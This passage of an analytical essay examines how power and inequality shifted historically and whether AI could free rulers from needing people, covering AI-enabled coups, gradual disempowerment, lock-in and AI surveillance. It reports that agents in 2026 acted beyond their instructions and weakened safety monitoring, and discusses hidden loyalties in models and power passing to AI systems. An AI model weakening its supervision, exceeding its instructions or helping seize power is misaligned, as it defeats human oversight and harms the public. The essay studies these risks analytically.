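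When a state collapses, everyone may suffer, but the rich have the most to lose because their positions and property depended on the state. Scheidel's earliest examples are the collapses of Old Kingdom Egypt and the Akkadian empire, about 4,000 years ago.

Most wars had no consistent effect on inequality, and conquest often enriched the winning elite. The two world wars were different because governments drew on almost the whole economy. Destruction, inflation and very high taxes wiped out large fortunes, and the wars also encouraged governments to extend political rights. But mass mobilisation does not always reduce inequality. The Napoleonic Wars and the American Civil War also involved huge armies, and their effects on inequality were mixed.

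Communist revolutions greatly reduced economic inequality but could concentrate power further, as under Stalin. Scheidel's evidence covers income and wealth, so it can't show that a disaster also spread power.

The Black Death probably did both in England. It killed perhaps half the population from 1348, leaving landlords to compete for workers. Parliament tried to hold wages down by law, but workers could often find a lord who paid more, and serfdom had largely disappeared by 1500. Economics Observatory's *How do large-scale pandemics affect inequality* reports that the share of households too poor for a basic but respectable standard of living fell from 41% in 1290 to 22% in 1381. Some of that fall may predate the plague, since the first figure is from almost sixty years before it.

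Inequality also fell after the Black Death in the Italian states with good records. Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, describes the plague's aftermath as one of only two periods in seven centuries when European inequality systematically declined, the other being the era of the world wars.

Later plagues killed on a similar scale without the same result. The plague of 1630 killed more than 46% of the people of Milan, and that of 1647–48 killed over 30% in Valencia. Naked Capitalism's *Pandemics and Inequality* (2020) shows no tendency for unskilled workers' wages to rise in either city. By then, wealthy families had become better at keeping their estates together, often by leaving most of the property to one heir, which may partly explain why inequality did not fall.

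Egypt may be an even clearer exception, because the Black Death itself struck there. Borsch (2014), in *Subsisting or Succumbing*, found that unskilled wages fell sharply between the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries and stayed very low. In an earlier book, he argued that Egypt's landholders acted together against their workers, while England's failed to. *Plagues, Wages and Economic Change* argues instead that wages also rose in the Middle East and stayed high for about two centuries. If Borsch is right, a labor shortage weakens an elite only when its members compete for workers.

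### Conceding the vote to avoid a revolution

An elite may give up some power because it fears losing all of it. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Acemoglu and Robinson argued that this was why several Western countries extended the vote in the nineteenth century. Elites could have offered the poor higher wages or public spending instead, but the poor had little reason to believe these would continue after the danger passed.

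Suppose that workers can organise a revolution this year, and that it would be worth 40 coins to each of them. The elite promises each worker 10 coins a year for the next twenty years. The workers know that it will pay only in years when they could revolt. If they expect to be able to revolt in one later year out of ten, the promise is worth

10 × (1 + 19 × 0.1) = 29 coins,

so they revolt. If the elite instead gives them the vote, and they can use it to secure even 5 coins a year, that is worth 100. The elite would rather concede this than lose everything in a revolution.

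The theory also predicts that a more frequent threat of revolt can make giving workers the vote unnecessary. If the workers expect to be able to revolt in half of the later years, the elite's promise is worth 105 coins to them, and they accept it. Acemoglu and Robinson used this to explain why Germany, which had Europe's strongest socialist movement, developed a welfare state while its emperor and landowners kept much of their power.

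Britain's Reform Act of 1832 fits the theory well. It followed riots in the countryside and a revolution in France, and it increased the electorate from roughly 500,000 to 800,000. The prime minister, Earl Grey, said he wanted to put an end to hopes of universal suffrage. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that places close to the riots were more likely to elect supporters of reform in 1831. This is better evidence than the timing alone, because they compared places that were more and less exposed to unrest.

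Russia is a counterexample. After strikes and mutinies in 1905, Nicholas II agreed to an elected parliament, the Duma. Most of the army stayed loyal, and the unrest subsided. In June 1907 the government dissolved the Duma and changed the electoral law without the Duma's consent, greatly reducing the representation of peasants and workers. Granting the vote did not solve the problem of trust, because the tsar still had the power to take it back.

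An elite might also extend the vote for reasons other than fear. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in 2004 that much of Britain's elite wanted politicians to spend less on favours and more on public goods, such as clean water for the growing cities, and that a larger electorate gave politicians a reason to do so. This seems to explain the later British reforms better than the reform of 1832, when the danger of revolt was greater.

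### What successors rebuild

Many of these changes did not last. Scheidel observes that new states eventually replaced the ones that failed, and that workers lost their bargaining power as populations recovered from plagues. The fall of one hierarchy is therefore weak evidence that hierarchy in general is declining.

New rulers can often use what remains of the old order. After the last western Roman emperor was deposed in 476, the Gothic kings of Italy kept the Roman tax system and many of its officials. In Egypt, provincial governors became largely independent when the Old Kingdom collapsed, but within about 150 years a king from Thebes had reunited the country and restored the pharaoh's authority. He still had officials who could write and keep accounts, and farmers who depended on the same narrow valley.

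Greece took a different course after its palace kingdoms fell around 1200 BCE. The Greeks lost Linear B, the script palace scribes had used for accounts, and when they began writing again centuries later, they used an alphabet that had not come from the palaces. By then many communities had become city-states, and Athens eventually let its male citizens vote on laws and elect commanders. But as Kilian points out, Athens also kept slaves, excluded women and conquered other cities. Losing the old offices probably made new forms of government easier to establish, though mountains and islands also made Greece harder to unite than the Nile valley.

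Kemp thinks that a deep enough collapse could help democracy by equalising wealth and discrediting the old rulers. He says people would also need ways to leave, fewer resources worth looting, and either a rejection of hierarchy or some memory of sharing power. Part of his evidence that ordinary people often benefited from collapse is that they grew taller after the western Roman Empire fell. Lighter taxes could explain this, but so could a smaller population with more land and food for each person. Kemp also accepts that someone usually tries to restore the fallen state, because people learned from its culture to admire domination.

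Conquest has become a much less common way for a state to end. Half of the countries on a map from 1816 no longer exist, but *State Death* (Fazal 2008) finds that few have disappeared since 1945. Countries that survive can still change their form of government. *Quantifying the ‘end of history’ through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach* uses more than two centuries of such changes to estimate a median lifetime of 69 ± 62 years for autocracies and 244 ± 310 years for full democracies. These estimates are too uncertain to show how long any particular regime will last. Governments between the two extremes were less stable, and in the short term partial democracies were more likely to become autocracies than to become full democracies.

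## Whether AI could end rulers' need for people

Even the most secure rulers in history depended on other people. Stalin could have almost anyone shot, but he needed peasants to grow grain and policemen to make the arrests. Several writers have argued since 2025 that artificial intelligence (AI) could end this dependence by doing the work that rulers have always needed people to do. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

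1. Rulers have needed large numbers of people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
2. This need gave people leverage, because they could refuse to cooperate unless they got something in return.
3. AI could replace people in all these roles.
4. Most people could therefore lose their leverage, and rulers would have much less reason to consider their interests.

Few people would dispute the first premise, but the second is only partly true. Slaves and serfs did essential work for centuries without gaining much influence. Being needed helped people mainly when they could also refuse together or go elsewhere, as English labourers could after the Black Death. AI could therefore weaken people either by making them unnecessary or by helping a ruler detect and break up collective refusal while he still needs them. The latter would probably require much less advanced technology.

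### Drift, neglect and seizure

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss of control that nobody plans. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems can't run without human work. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper AI will outgrow one that doesn't, and a government that lets AI run its administration may gain on its rivals. Each decision makes sense by itself. Over time, though, the state gets more of its revenue from AI companies' profits, AI does more of the policing and drafts more of the laws, and those in power need less from citizens. Elections might continue, with politicians relying on AI to tell them which policies would work and even what the law is.

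In the milder outcome, people are rich but have little influence. In the worst, they cannot afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that fixing a problem in one area can cause trouble in another. For example, if the state taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, people rely heavily on the state instead of on employers, even though the state no longer needs them.

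Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, put more weight on incentives. Governments build schools partly because educated workers pay more tax, and companies pay high salaries because skilled employees can leave. People can also threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting or rebelling. Drago and Laine argue that once AI does the work, governments and companies lose their economic reason to invest in people, much as some oil-rich governments neglect their citizens. They expect companies to stop hiring junior staff, then remove one layer of employees after another until only the top executives remain.

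*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers deliberate seizures of power. The leaders of a coup normally need many soldiers and officials to take part, or at least to stand aside. AI could change this if a head of state deployed systems loyal only to him, if a developer built hidden loyalties into systems that the army later used, or if a small group had sole access to AI that was exceptionally good at planning or hacking. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, adds that the force need not be large, since a few battalions have sometimes taken over a country by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene.

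These writers disagree about who would end up in charge. In an AI-enabled coup, a president or a few company executives take power on purpose. Under the intelligence curse, governments and the owners of AI, land and energy gain power by following ordinary self-interest, without needing to conspire. Kulveit and colleagues think power could pass to the AI systems themselves, so that even politicians and billionaires lose control.

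The disagreement matters because the two dangers require different safeguards. Inspecting military AI for hidden loyalties could stop a coup, but it wouldn't stop a government from lawfully taxing AI profits and gradually defunding its schools. The dangers could also reinforce each other, since a population that has lost its economic importance would be less able to resist a coup.

### A ruler with a second income

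Olson's stationary bandit shows what a new source of income would change. In the earlier example, a tax rate of t brought him 100t(1 − t) sacks, with a maximum of 25. Suppose that machines now bring him another 225, so that his income is

225 + 100t(1 − t).

This is still highest at t = 1/2, because the 225 sacks don't depend on the tax rate. The machines therefore give him no reason to tax the villagers more or less. But if he ruined their economy, he would lose 25 of his 250 sacks, or 10% of his income, instead of all of it.

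That difference weakens the villagers' threats. Suppose his guards cost 15 sacks a year. Without the machines, he couldn't pay them during a general strike, so he would have to settle quickly. The machines would let him pay the guards fifteen times over and wait for the villagers to go hungry.

With the machines, he would also lose more by sharing power. Suppose the villagers demand an assembly that would spend half his revenue on things they want, and threaten to strike for a year if he refuses. Without the machines, he would lose 12.5 sacks a year to the assembly and 25 to the strike, so he might well agree if he expects more strikes. With the machines, he would lose 125 sacks a year to the assembly and still only 25 to a strike.

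But the model does not support everything Drago and Laine infer. A school that costs 5 sacks and raises tax revenue by 10 is worth building however much the ruler earns from machines. It stops being worth building only if the machines also make the villagers' work less valuable, so that the school raises revenue by, say, 3. AI might compete with teachers and accountants for their jobs, which oil does not do, so the comparison with oil may understate the danger.

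The ruler also might not receive the 225 sacks. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models European welfare states in which automation moves income from wages to capital, which governments tax more lightly. In the model, tax receipts grow, but more slowly than the economy. A government that wanted to fund itself from AI would have to rewrite its tax laws, probably against the wishes of the companies that own the AI.

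The position paper *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments should pass a token tax early, while they still have an incentive to look after their citizens. The revenue could pay for public services, but the tax would not make the state need its citizens again.

A ruler who lived on income from machines would still need the people who ran them. If three companies supplied the 225 sacks, their owners could together threaten 90% of his revenue, which would give them far more bargaining power than the villagers have. AI might therefore reduce the number of people whose support a ruler needs without ending his dependence on others.

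### Workers, clerks, police and soldiers

Paid work done on a computer provides some of the best evidence of how far AI has replaced people. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 projects that professionals had already completed, such as building a game, designing a product or analysing data. Half had taken a person more than 11.5 hours. The study gave the same instructions and files to AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Trained evaluators then judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's.

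The best agent passed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. By November 2026 the figure was 41.3%, according to *Claude Fable 5.2*, the AI company Anthropic's page about its new model. Two other recent models in the same comparison passed about 21%.

That is a very large rise for thirteen months, but it does not mean AI can do 41% of jobs. The index leaves out physical work and projects that require dealing with other people. Freelancers also had little political leverage before AI, because clients can usually hire someone else. Dockers, nurses and electricity workers are more likely to be able to bring a country to a halt.

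Workers' leverage need not fall steadily as AI automates more of their work. Suppose that running a power grid takes ten kinds of work and AI learns to do nine of them. The people who do the tenth can still cut the power, and they may be able to demand more than before. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly predicts that people with the remaining scarce abilities may capture most of the gains where strong bottlenecks remain. Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible future in which wages rise at first and collapse shortly before automation is complete. Rising wages would therefore be poor evidence that workers will keep their leverage.

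Government offices are a harder case than freelance projects, because the people affected by mistakes cannot switch to another provider. In Anthropic's comparison, the test closest to routine administration covers business workflows, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored highest on it, at 53.9%, while Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%. These results suggest that AI could take over a good deal of clerical work, but that an office would still need people to catch its errors.

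Governments sometimes automate officials' work before the technology is reliable. From 2016, Australia's "Robodebt" scheme used a crude estimate of income to automatically accuse hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients of owing money. Many of them owed nothing. Officials had previously checked such cases by hand and might have noticed when a demand made no sense. Robodebt removed that check using software far simpler than modern AI.

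Police work combines watching people with physically stopping them, and AI is much better suited to the watching. In 1989 the East German secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and well over 150,000 informants in a country of 16 million. Much of their work consisted of listening, reading and writing reports, which AI could do at a fraction of the cost. But surveillance alone could not disperse a large crowd. On 9 October 1989 some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces let them pass. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a state with advanced AI might instead predict unrest and stop it before a crowd formed, which is plausible but so far unproven.

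Armies show a similar division. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that AI agents that combine intelligence reports and help manage battles can leave human judgement with little real effect on those tasks, and that a ban on them is unrealistic. But these agents do the work of analysts and staff officers, not infantry. In the war in Ukraine, drones came to cause a large share of the casualties, yet both armies still needed many soldiers to hold ground.

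Robots that could replace soldiers or riot police seem further off, though the software is improving. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a simulated robotics test, compared with 27.6% for the previous model. A simulation leaves out most of the difficulties a robot would face in policing a street or fighting in a trench, including people trying to disable it.

By late 2026, the third premise was strongest for computer work and weakest for physical force. If replacement continues in that order, rulers will stop needing many office workers and the taxes they pay while still needing soldiers and police. The commanders of those forces, rather than the ruler, might then be the first to gain. Depending on a single armed group is dangerous, as Egypt's sultans learned from their Mamluks.

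### Would AI officials obey?

A ruler who could replace his commanders too would have little to fear from regime insiders, who brought down most of the dictators in Svolik's data. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs use the term "unitary leadership" for a leader who carries out his will through loyal AI and no longer needs generals, intelligence chiefs or senior officials. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI systems, unlike human officials, would not take bribes, build a following or refuse orders on grounds of conscience, but only if someone has successfully controlled these systems.

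Nobody can yet guarantee such control. During 2026, OpenAI disclosed a series of cases in which its agents had acted against or beyond their instructions. Some had weakened the company's safety monitoring while carrying out routine tasks. OpenAI thought the agents might have been too persistent in trying to finish their work, but said it had no satisfying explanation. These cases were not political rebellions, but a ruler has good reason to hesitate before arming agents that sometimes weaken their own supervision. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that people planning to seize power might fear that the AI would turn on them.

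The unreliability of AI would do little to protect the public. When soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd, it is often because they sympathise with it or have relatives in it. An AI agent that ignores an instruction in order to finish a task has no such tie to the public, and its disobedience could as easily harm protesters as protect them. Failures of control therefore weaken the case that rulers would gain from AI, but they are not evidence that the public would keep its leverage. They also make it more likely that power would pass to the AI systems.

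Even perfectly obedient AI might obey someone other than the ruler, such as the company that trained it or a foreign government that hacked it, and the ruler might not find out until a crisis. Using many copies of one model would add to the risk. Human soldiers decide separately while watching what others do, and in Beijing in 1989 the authorities could replace a general who refused before others joined him. Copies of the same model would probably react to an order in much the same way, so either nearly all would refuse or hardly any would.

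This could be an advantage if developers trained AI to refuse illegal orders. 80,000 Hours recommends training AI to follow the law and having auditors check it for secret loyalties. An army of such systems might be harder to turn against the public than an army of frightened conscripts. But the safeguard would fail once someone could retrain the systems, and a government that controlled the training could also rewrite the law.

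### Rights that do not depend on usefulness

Law and custom already protect many people who have little economic power, including people whose labour no ruler needs. Most pensioners in rich democracies have stopped working, but they vote in large numbers, and governments are usually afraid to cut their pensions. The victims of Australia's Robodebt scheme were mostly poor, but a legal challenge led the government to concede in 2019 that it had no lawful basis for the debts.

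Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions are slow to change, but they expect incentives to outweigh them in the long run. The comparison with pensioners is also imperfect, because pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and court rulings on their pensions depend on human officials to carry them out. No society has yet tested what happens when almost everyone is in the pensioners' position.

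Oil and mining provide a partial test, with mixed results. By Drago and Laine's own figures, Norway gets about 30% of its government revenue from oil, and the Democratic Republic of Congo gets about a third of its revenue from mining. Yet Norway is among the best-governed countries in the world and Congo is among the poorest, so the share of revenue from natural resources cannot by itself determine how a government treats its people.

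Norway had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil. It has since put the proceeds into a fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine reply that few countries have institutions that good and that building them takes a long time. This concern is serious for weak democracies and autocracies, but less persuasive for long-established democracies, which oil has seldom destroyed.

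Autocracies with similar resource income can also behave very differently. Drago and Laine cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each had resource rents of just over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. The paper on token taxes does not account for this contrast when it lists Oman among the countries where most people live in abject poverty.

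Eibl and Hertog explain such differences largely by the threat of revolt. Sultan Qaboos of Oman came to power in 1970 during a rebellion in the south, so he had good reason to win people over. His generosity counts against a simple resource curse but supports the argument from lost dependence, because the people he was generous to might otherwise have overthrown him. If surveillance and armed drones made revolt hopeless, a future sultan might see less need to provide public services such as hospitals.

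The link between paying taxes and having influence may already be weaker than this argument assumes. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that the people with the most political influence are often those who do not pay their fair share. If so, ordinary citizens would lose less by ceasing to be the main taxpayers, because paying taxes gave them little influence. This also suggests that the owners of AI could have great influence over a government while contributing little to its budget.

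Ownership could give citizens a different kind of leverage. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes an arrangement intended to give people something like workers' power to withhold their labour. For example, a country might give every adult control of a small share of its computing power, which companies would have to rent. Millions of people could then refuse to rent out their shares. But the government would have to enforce this right against powerful companies, and it could revoke the right once it felt safe, as Russia's tsar did with much of what he had conceded in 1905.

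AI could also make citizens more effective. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that people could send AI agents that know their preferences to public consultations they have no time to attend. 80,000 Hours adds that competition between companies might give everyone access to good AI, and that AI could make government more transparent. These tools might help people discover how many others share their views, which was hard in eastern Europe before 1989. They would be much less useful if the government had better AI or controlled the systems people relied on. Officials might also have no reason to listen to an agent at a public hearing, however well it argued.

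People may have considerable time to respond. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that how quickly AI's effects arrive will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. Armies and tax offices rarely reorganise in a year. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes the related criticism that *Gradual Disempowerment* assumes AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power. People who noticed they were losing power could vote for limits, or strike while rulers still needed their labour.

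But the institutions that protect people can be slow too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that many of them keep rigid schedules. Even in a pandemic, the American drug regulator held its key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. Faster decisions can also be worse. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban missile crisis, believed the United States would have chosen a much riskier course if it had had to decide within 24 hours.

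Slow change helps ordinary people only if parliaments and courts adapt before the army and police are automated. The order also mattered in England, where Parliament was strong before the tax service was.

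## Whether power gained through AI would concentrate further and last

Whether an early lead in AI would grow is a separate question from whether it would last. A company might extend its lead for five years and then lose everything to a rival's invention, while a cautious dictator might hold the same modest share of world power for centuries. The evidence on growth comes mostly from the AI industry, and the evidence on how long power lasts comes from how past rulers lost it.

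### How a lead could grow

A laboratory that uses AI to automate its AI research should get its next model sooner, and can then use that model to develop the one after. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that AI was already speeding up research at one leading laboratory. It expected that AI would be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, although other forecasters expect this to take much longer.

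William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse show in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* how acceleration would affect a small lead. Suppose that two economies follow the same path, but one is a period ahead. If size at time t is e^t, which is ordinary exponential growth, the leader always stays 2.7 times as large. If growth itself speeds up, so that size is e^(t²), the leader is larger by a factor of

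e^((t+1)² − t²) = e^(2t+1).

This is 20 at t = 1 and about 150 at t = 2. The follower is still only one period behind, but much more now happens in each period.

A lag in months is hard to interpret without knowing how fast AI is improving. If AI's abilities double every year, a rival six months behind has 71% of the leader's ability. If they double every three months, the same rival has 25%.

Research will speed up only if AI's help outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes a fifth less time than the one before, five doublings take about 40 months, compared with about 98 if each takes a quarter more time. Experiments also need scarce chips, and extra AI researchers cannot make up for a shortage of them. 80,000 Hours accepts that the feedback could fade and let slower developers catch up.

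Large companies also have lower costs per customer. If a model costs $10 billion to train, a company with 100 million customers has to recover $100 from each, while one with 10 million has to recover $1,000. Companies can then use their profits to buy political influence. *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (Frey, 2025) warns that established companies lobby for rules, such as licensing requirements, that keep newcomers out. But the AI industry funds both sides of the debate over regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund that investors and executives launched in 2025 with more than $100 million, backs candidates who favour light regulation, while Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to a group that supports stronger safeguards.

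### Many models, few machines

Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which squares each company's share of a market, adds up the squares and multiplies by 10,000. A market split equally among four companies scores 2,500, and a monopoly scores 10,000. American authorities call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the index to each stage of AI production, using figures available in July 2026.

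| Stage | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of leading models | 19% (one company) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three companies) | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | 74% (three companies) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one company) | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC, Taiwan) | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML, Netherlands) | about 10,000 |
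| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 |

Concentration is lowest among the companies that attract the most public attention and highest among their suppliers. But the figure for models is probably too low, because it comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets customers switch easily between models, and leaves out customers who buy directly from a single developer.

Concentration is much higher when the index counts countries instead of companies. By developer, the HHI for the production of leading models was about 490 in 2025. By country, it rose from 2,977 in 2023 to a provisional 5,539 in 2026, because almost all the developers are American or Chinese. Neither country is clearly dominant. In 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 leading models that Akimitsu counted, and American ones released 68.

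A supplier's power over AI developers comes mainly from its ability to stop supplying them. If gallium makes up 0.1% of the cost of a chip, a tenfold rise in the price of gallium raises the chip's cost by less than 1%, but without gallium the manufacturer cannot make the chip. China began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024.

This gives a few suppliers great leverage, but it also limits what any AI developer can do alone. An American company that wanted to dominate the world would still need Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. The limit may not be permanent. China's hold on gallium, for example, comes from its refineries, not its geology, so other countries could build their own, and a government with a strong enough lead in AI might be able to do so quickly.

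### How far rivals can keep up

By late 2026 several companies in the United States and China had models of similar strength. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were Chinese and some months behind the leaders. Once thousands of people have copied a model, a government or company can't withdraw it the way it can cut off access to an online service.

This is good evidence that no developer had a secure monopoly, but weaker evidence that power was spreading, because the leading laboratories had stronger models they had not released. Anyone who downloads a model also needs chips to run it, and a group that can run a thousand copies is at a severe disadvantage against one that can run ten million.

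*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that the first group to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, could neutralise its opponents and make its dominance permanent. To do so, it would need an overwhelming lead before rivals could copy its methods, steal the model or attack its data centres. If progress sped up sharply, rivals only months behind would have little time to respond, but otherwise they would have a good chance of responding in time.

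A leader in AI could also turn a temporary advantage into a more lasting one. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of Russia, which used better weapons to expand across a continent and still holds most of that land. They suggest that the leader in AI might buy up scarce minerals and sites for power stations before others saw their value, or claim resources in space.

### The argument for lock-in

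Past rulers with an enormous lead over their rivals still lost power eventually. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AI could change this. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as skilled people. The paper defines lock-in as a sharp fall in uncertainty about how some feature of society will turn out in the long run. Under this definition, a society could keep changing after lock-in as long as the long-run outcome for that feature was no longer much in doubt.

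MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) describes how power gained through AI might last. In its scenario, a dominant government writes a constitution, trains an AGI to enforce it and puts the AGI in charge of robot soldiers and police. The government stores copies of the AGI in several places so that nobody can destroy them all. Later versions may drift from their original goals as they learn, so the government regularly reloads the first version to check them. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could ask the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they had meant.

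The government need not achieve all this at once. In what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity", leaders who are secure for ten years use that time to secure the next twenty, then the next forty. The argument depends on how quickly their risk of losing power falls. If it stays at 10% per period, they have only a 35% chance of keeping power for ten periods. If it starts at 10% and halves each period, they have about an 81% chance of never losing power. In the studies of how long states last, the risk did not fall with age, so AI would have to change a very old pattern.

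MacAskill accepts that history has been in constant flux, but replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles. The comparison shows only that constant change can end. Holden Karnofsky had argued that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021) he called lock-in a weak point of his case and described his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy". Forethought's essay is more detailed, but it still relies on technologies that nobody has built. Its claims are easier to judge against the specific dangers that brought down earlier regimes.

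### Heirs and insiders

Even the most secure dictators have lost power when they died. Forethought imagines Stalin training an AI to imitate his personality and filling the Politburo, police and army with copies of it. Such a government would never face a succession. But each copy would presumably be as suspicious and ambitious as Stalin himself, and copies in different posts would learn different things and might come to distrust each other.

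An AI loyal to a constitution is a more plausible answer to the problem of succession. Machines that obeyed an office could serve each new holder, unlike al-Salih's Mamluks, who killed his son. Heirs could still fight over who held the office unless the rules of succession were clear and the machines enforced them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could also stay loyal more reliably than human supporters, because a regime could save a loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. The regime would have to be sure the saved model was loyal, since every copy would share any hidden flaw. The model would also understand the world less and less well unless it kept learning, and it may not stay loyal if it does.

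*Algorithmic A-Legality* argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because AI agents could break the law or undermine the regime, and a government can't deter them with punishment or win their loyalty. This objection is strong if developers control AI as imperfectly as they did in 2026. It would be much weaker if they learned to give AI reliable goals, because AI with the goal of obeying the government would do so without threats.

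The people who train, repair and update the machines would still be a danger to a ruler. Insiders brought down about two thirds of the dictators in Svolik's data, and AI would probably reduce the number of insiders a ruler depends on, but not to zero. A ruler could watch twenty engineers more easily than twenty thousand officers, but each engineer could do far more damage than an officer could.

### Rulers who cannot see discontent

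Frightened people hide their opinions, so repression can leave a ruler unaware of how many people oppose him. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026) model this problem in *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* In their model, repression can also leave the opposition unsure how popular the ruler is. His ignorance may therefore be less dangerous than it seems, because his opponents do not know whether a revolt would attract support.

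AI can read far more messages than any secret police, but it learns from what people are willing to write. A paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) argues that more repression makes the training data less informative, so the AI performs worse. IGCC's *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* points to a workaround in which censorship software is trained on uncensored writing from democracies. That could teach the software to recognise criticism, but it would not reveal which citizens had stopped voicing it.

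*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) adds that a ruler has to choose between punishing innocent people and missing real opponents. Suppose a system is 99% accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one suspect in a thousand is a threat. The police can either pursue everyone flagged and create new enemies, or demand stronger evidence and miss some of the ten.

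Anastasopoulos and Lian overstate their case when they conclude that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic. A system that wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 100,000 would produce about ten false alarms. AI could also examine the 10,000 suspects more closely at little cost. Their better argument is that people adapt by using code words and leaving their phones at home, while local officials adjust the figures to please their superiors.

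Their cases show that these problems can embarrass a regime without ending it. In 2022, officials in the Chinese province of Henan reportedly turned the health codes on bank depositors' phones red to stop them from travelling to a protest. Anger at such controls contributed to demonstrations that November, and the government soon dropped most of its pandemic restrictions, but the Communist Party stayed in power. In Iran, cameras that detected women without headscarves did not prevent enormous protests in January 2026. The regime survived by shooting people, and Anastasopoulos and Lian write that more than thirty thousand may have died. AI had not solved the rulers' problem of information in either country, but they still had enough loyal forces to stay in power.

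### Foreign rivals

A regime that controls its own people perfectly can still lose a war. Forethought describes two ways AI might end this danger. One country could become so strong that it had no rivals, or defence could become so much easier than attack that no country could conquer another. In the second case, several locked-in regimes might coexist.

Earlier periods when defence had the advantage did not last. Castles protected nobles until cannon could destroy the walls. Forethought expects new technology to stop causing such reversals once people have invented nearly everything they can, but nobody knows when that would be. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a drone swarm is much cheaper to build than to stop, so current weapons may favour attackers. They think distant star systems might be easy to defend, but that would not help a ruler defend territory on Earth.

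Preventing change also puts a regime at a disadvantage against its rivals. Frey contrasts Zelenograd, the Soviet Union's centrally planned electronics city, with Silicon Valley, where many companies could try different ideas. The Soviet Union fell behind as computers became more important. A locked-in regime that suppressed new ideas could fall behind in the same way if a freer rival still existed.

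AI therefore seems less able to remove foreign rivals than the other dangers past regimes faced, as long as China and the United States remain close in AI capability. A dictator who ruled the whole world would have no foreign rivals, so whether a dictator's power would last depends heavily on how far one country's lead grows.

### Dividing the public to govern it

Rulers in democracies could use AI to keep power by changing public opinion, without robot armies or rigged elections. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models an elite that needs majority support for its policies and can pay to change public opinion. The elite does not know what policy it will want later.

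Suppose 70% of voters support a policy that the elite also wants this year, but there is an even chance that the elite will want the opposite next year. Getting its way is worth 50 to the elite, and moving opinion by x percentage points costs x²/10. If the elite waits, it has an even chance of needing to move opinion by 20 points at a cost of 40, so its expected cost is 20. If it lowers support to about 63% now, it pays 4.4 this year and an expected 8.9 next year, for a total of 13.3. The elite therefore weakens support for a policy it likes, because a closely divided public will be cheaper to sway if the elite changes its mind.

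Cheaper persuasion can make it worthwhile for an elite to shift public opinion even where people largely agree. If support starts at 90%, the elite leaves it alone, because changing the majority would cost 160. If AI cuts the cost of persuasion to a tenth, the elite lowers support to about 77%.

A second elite with opposite aims makes the outcome less predictable. When public opinion is closely divided, the next government can easily reverse the majority, so the elite in power may try to build one too large for its rival to overturn. Competition can then make the public more united around an opinion that an elite has paid to promote.

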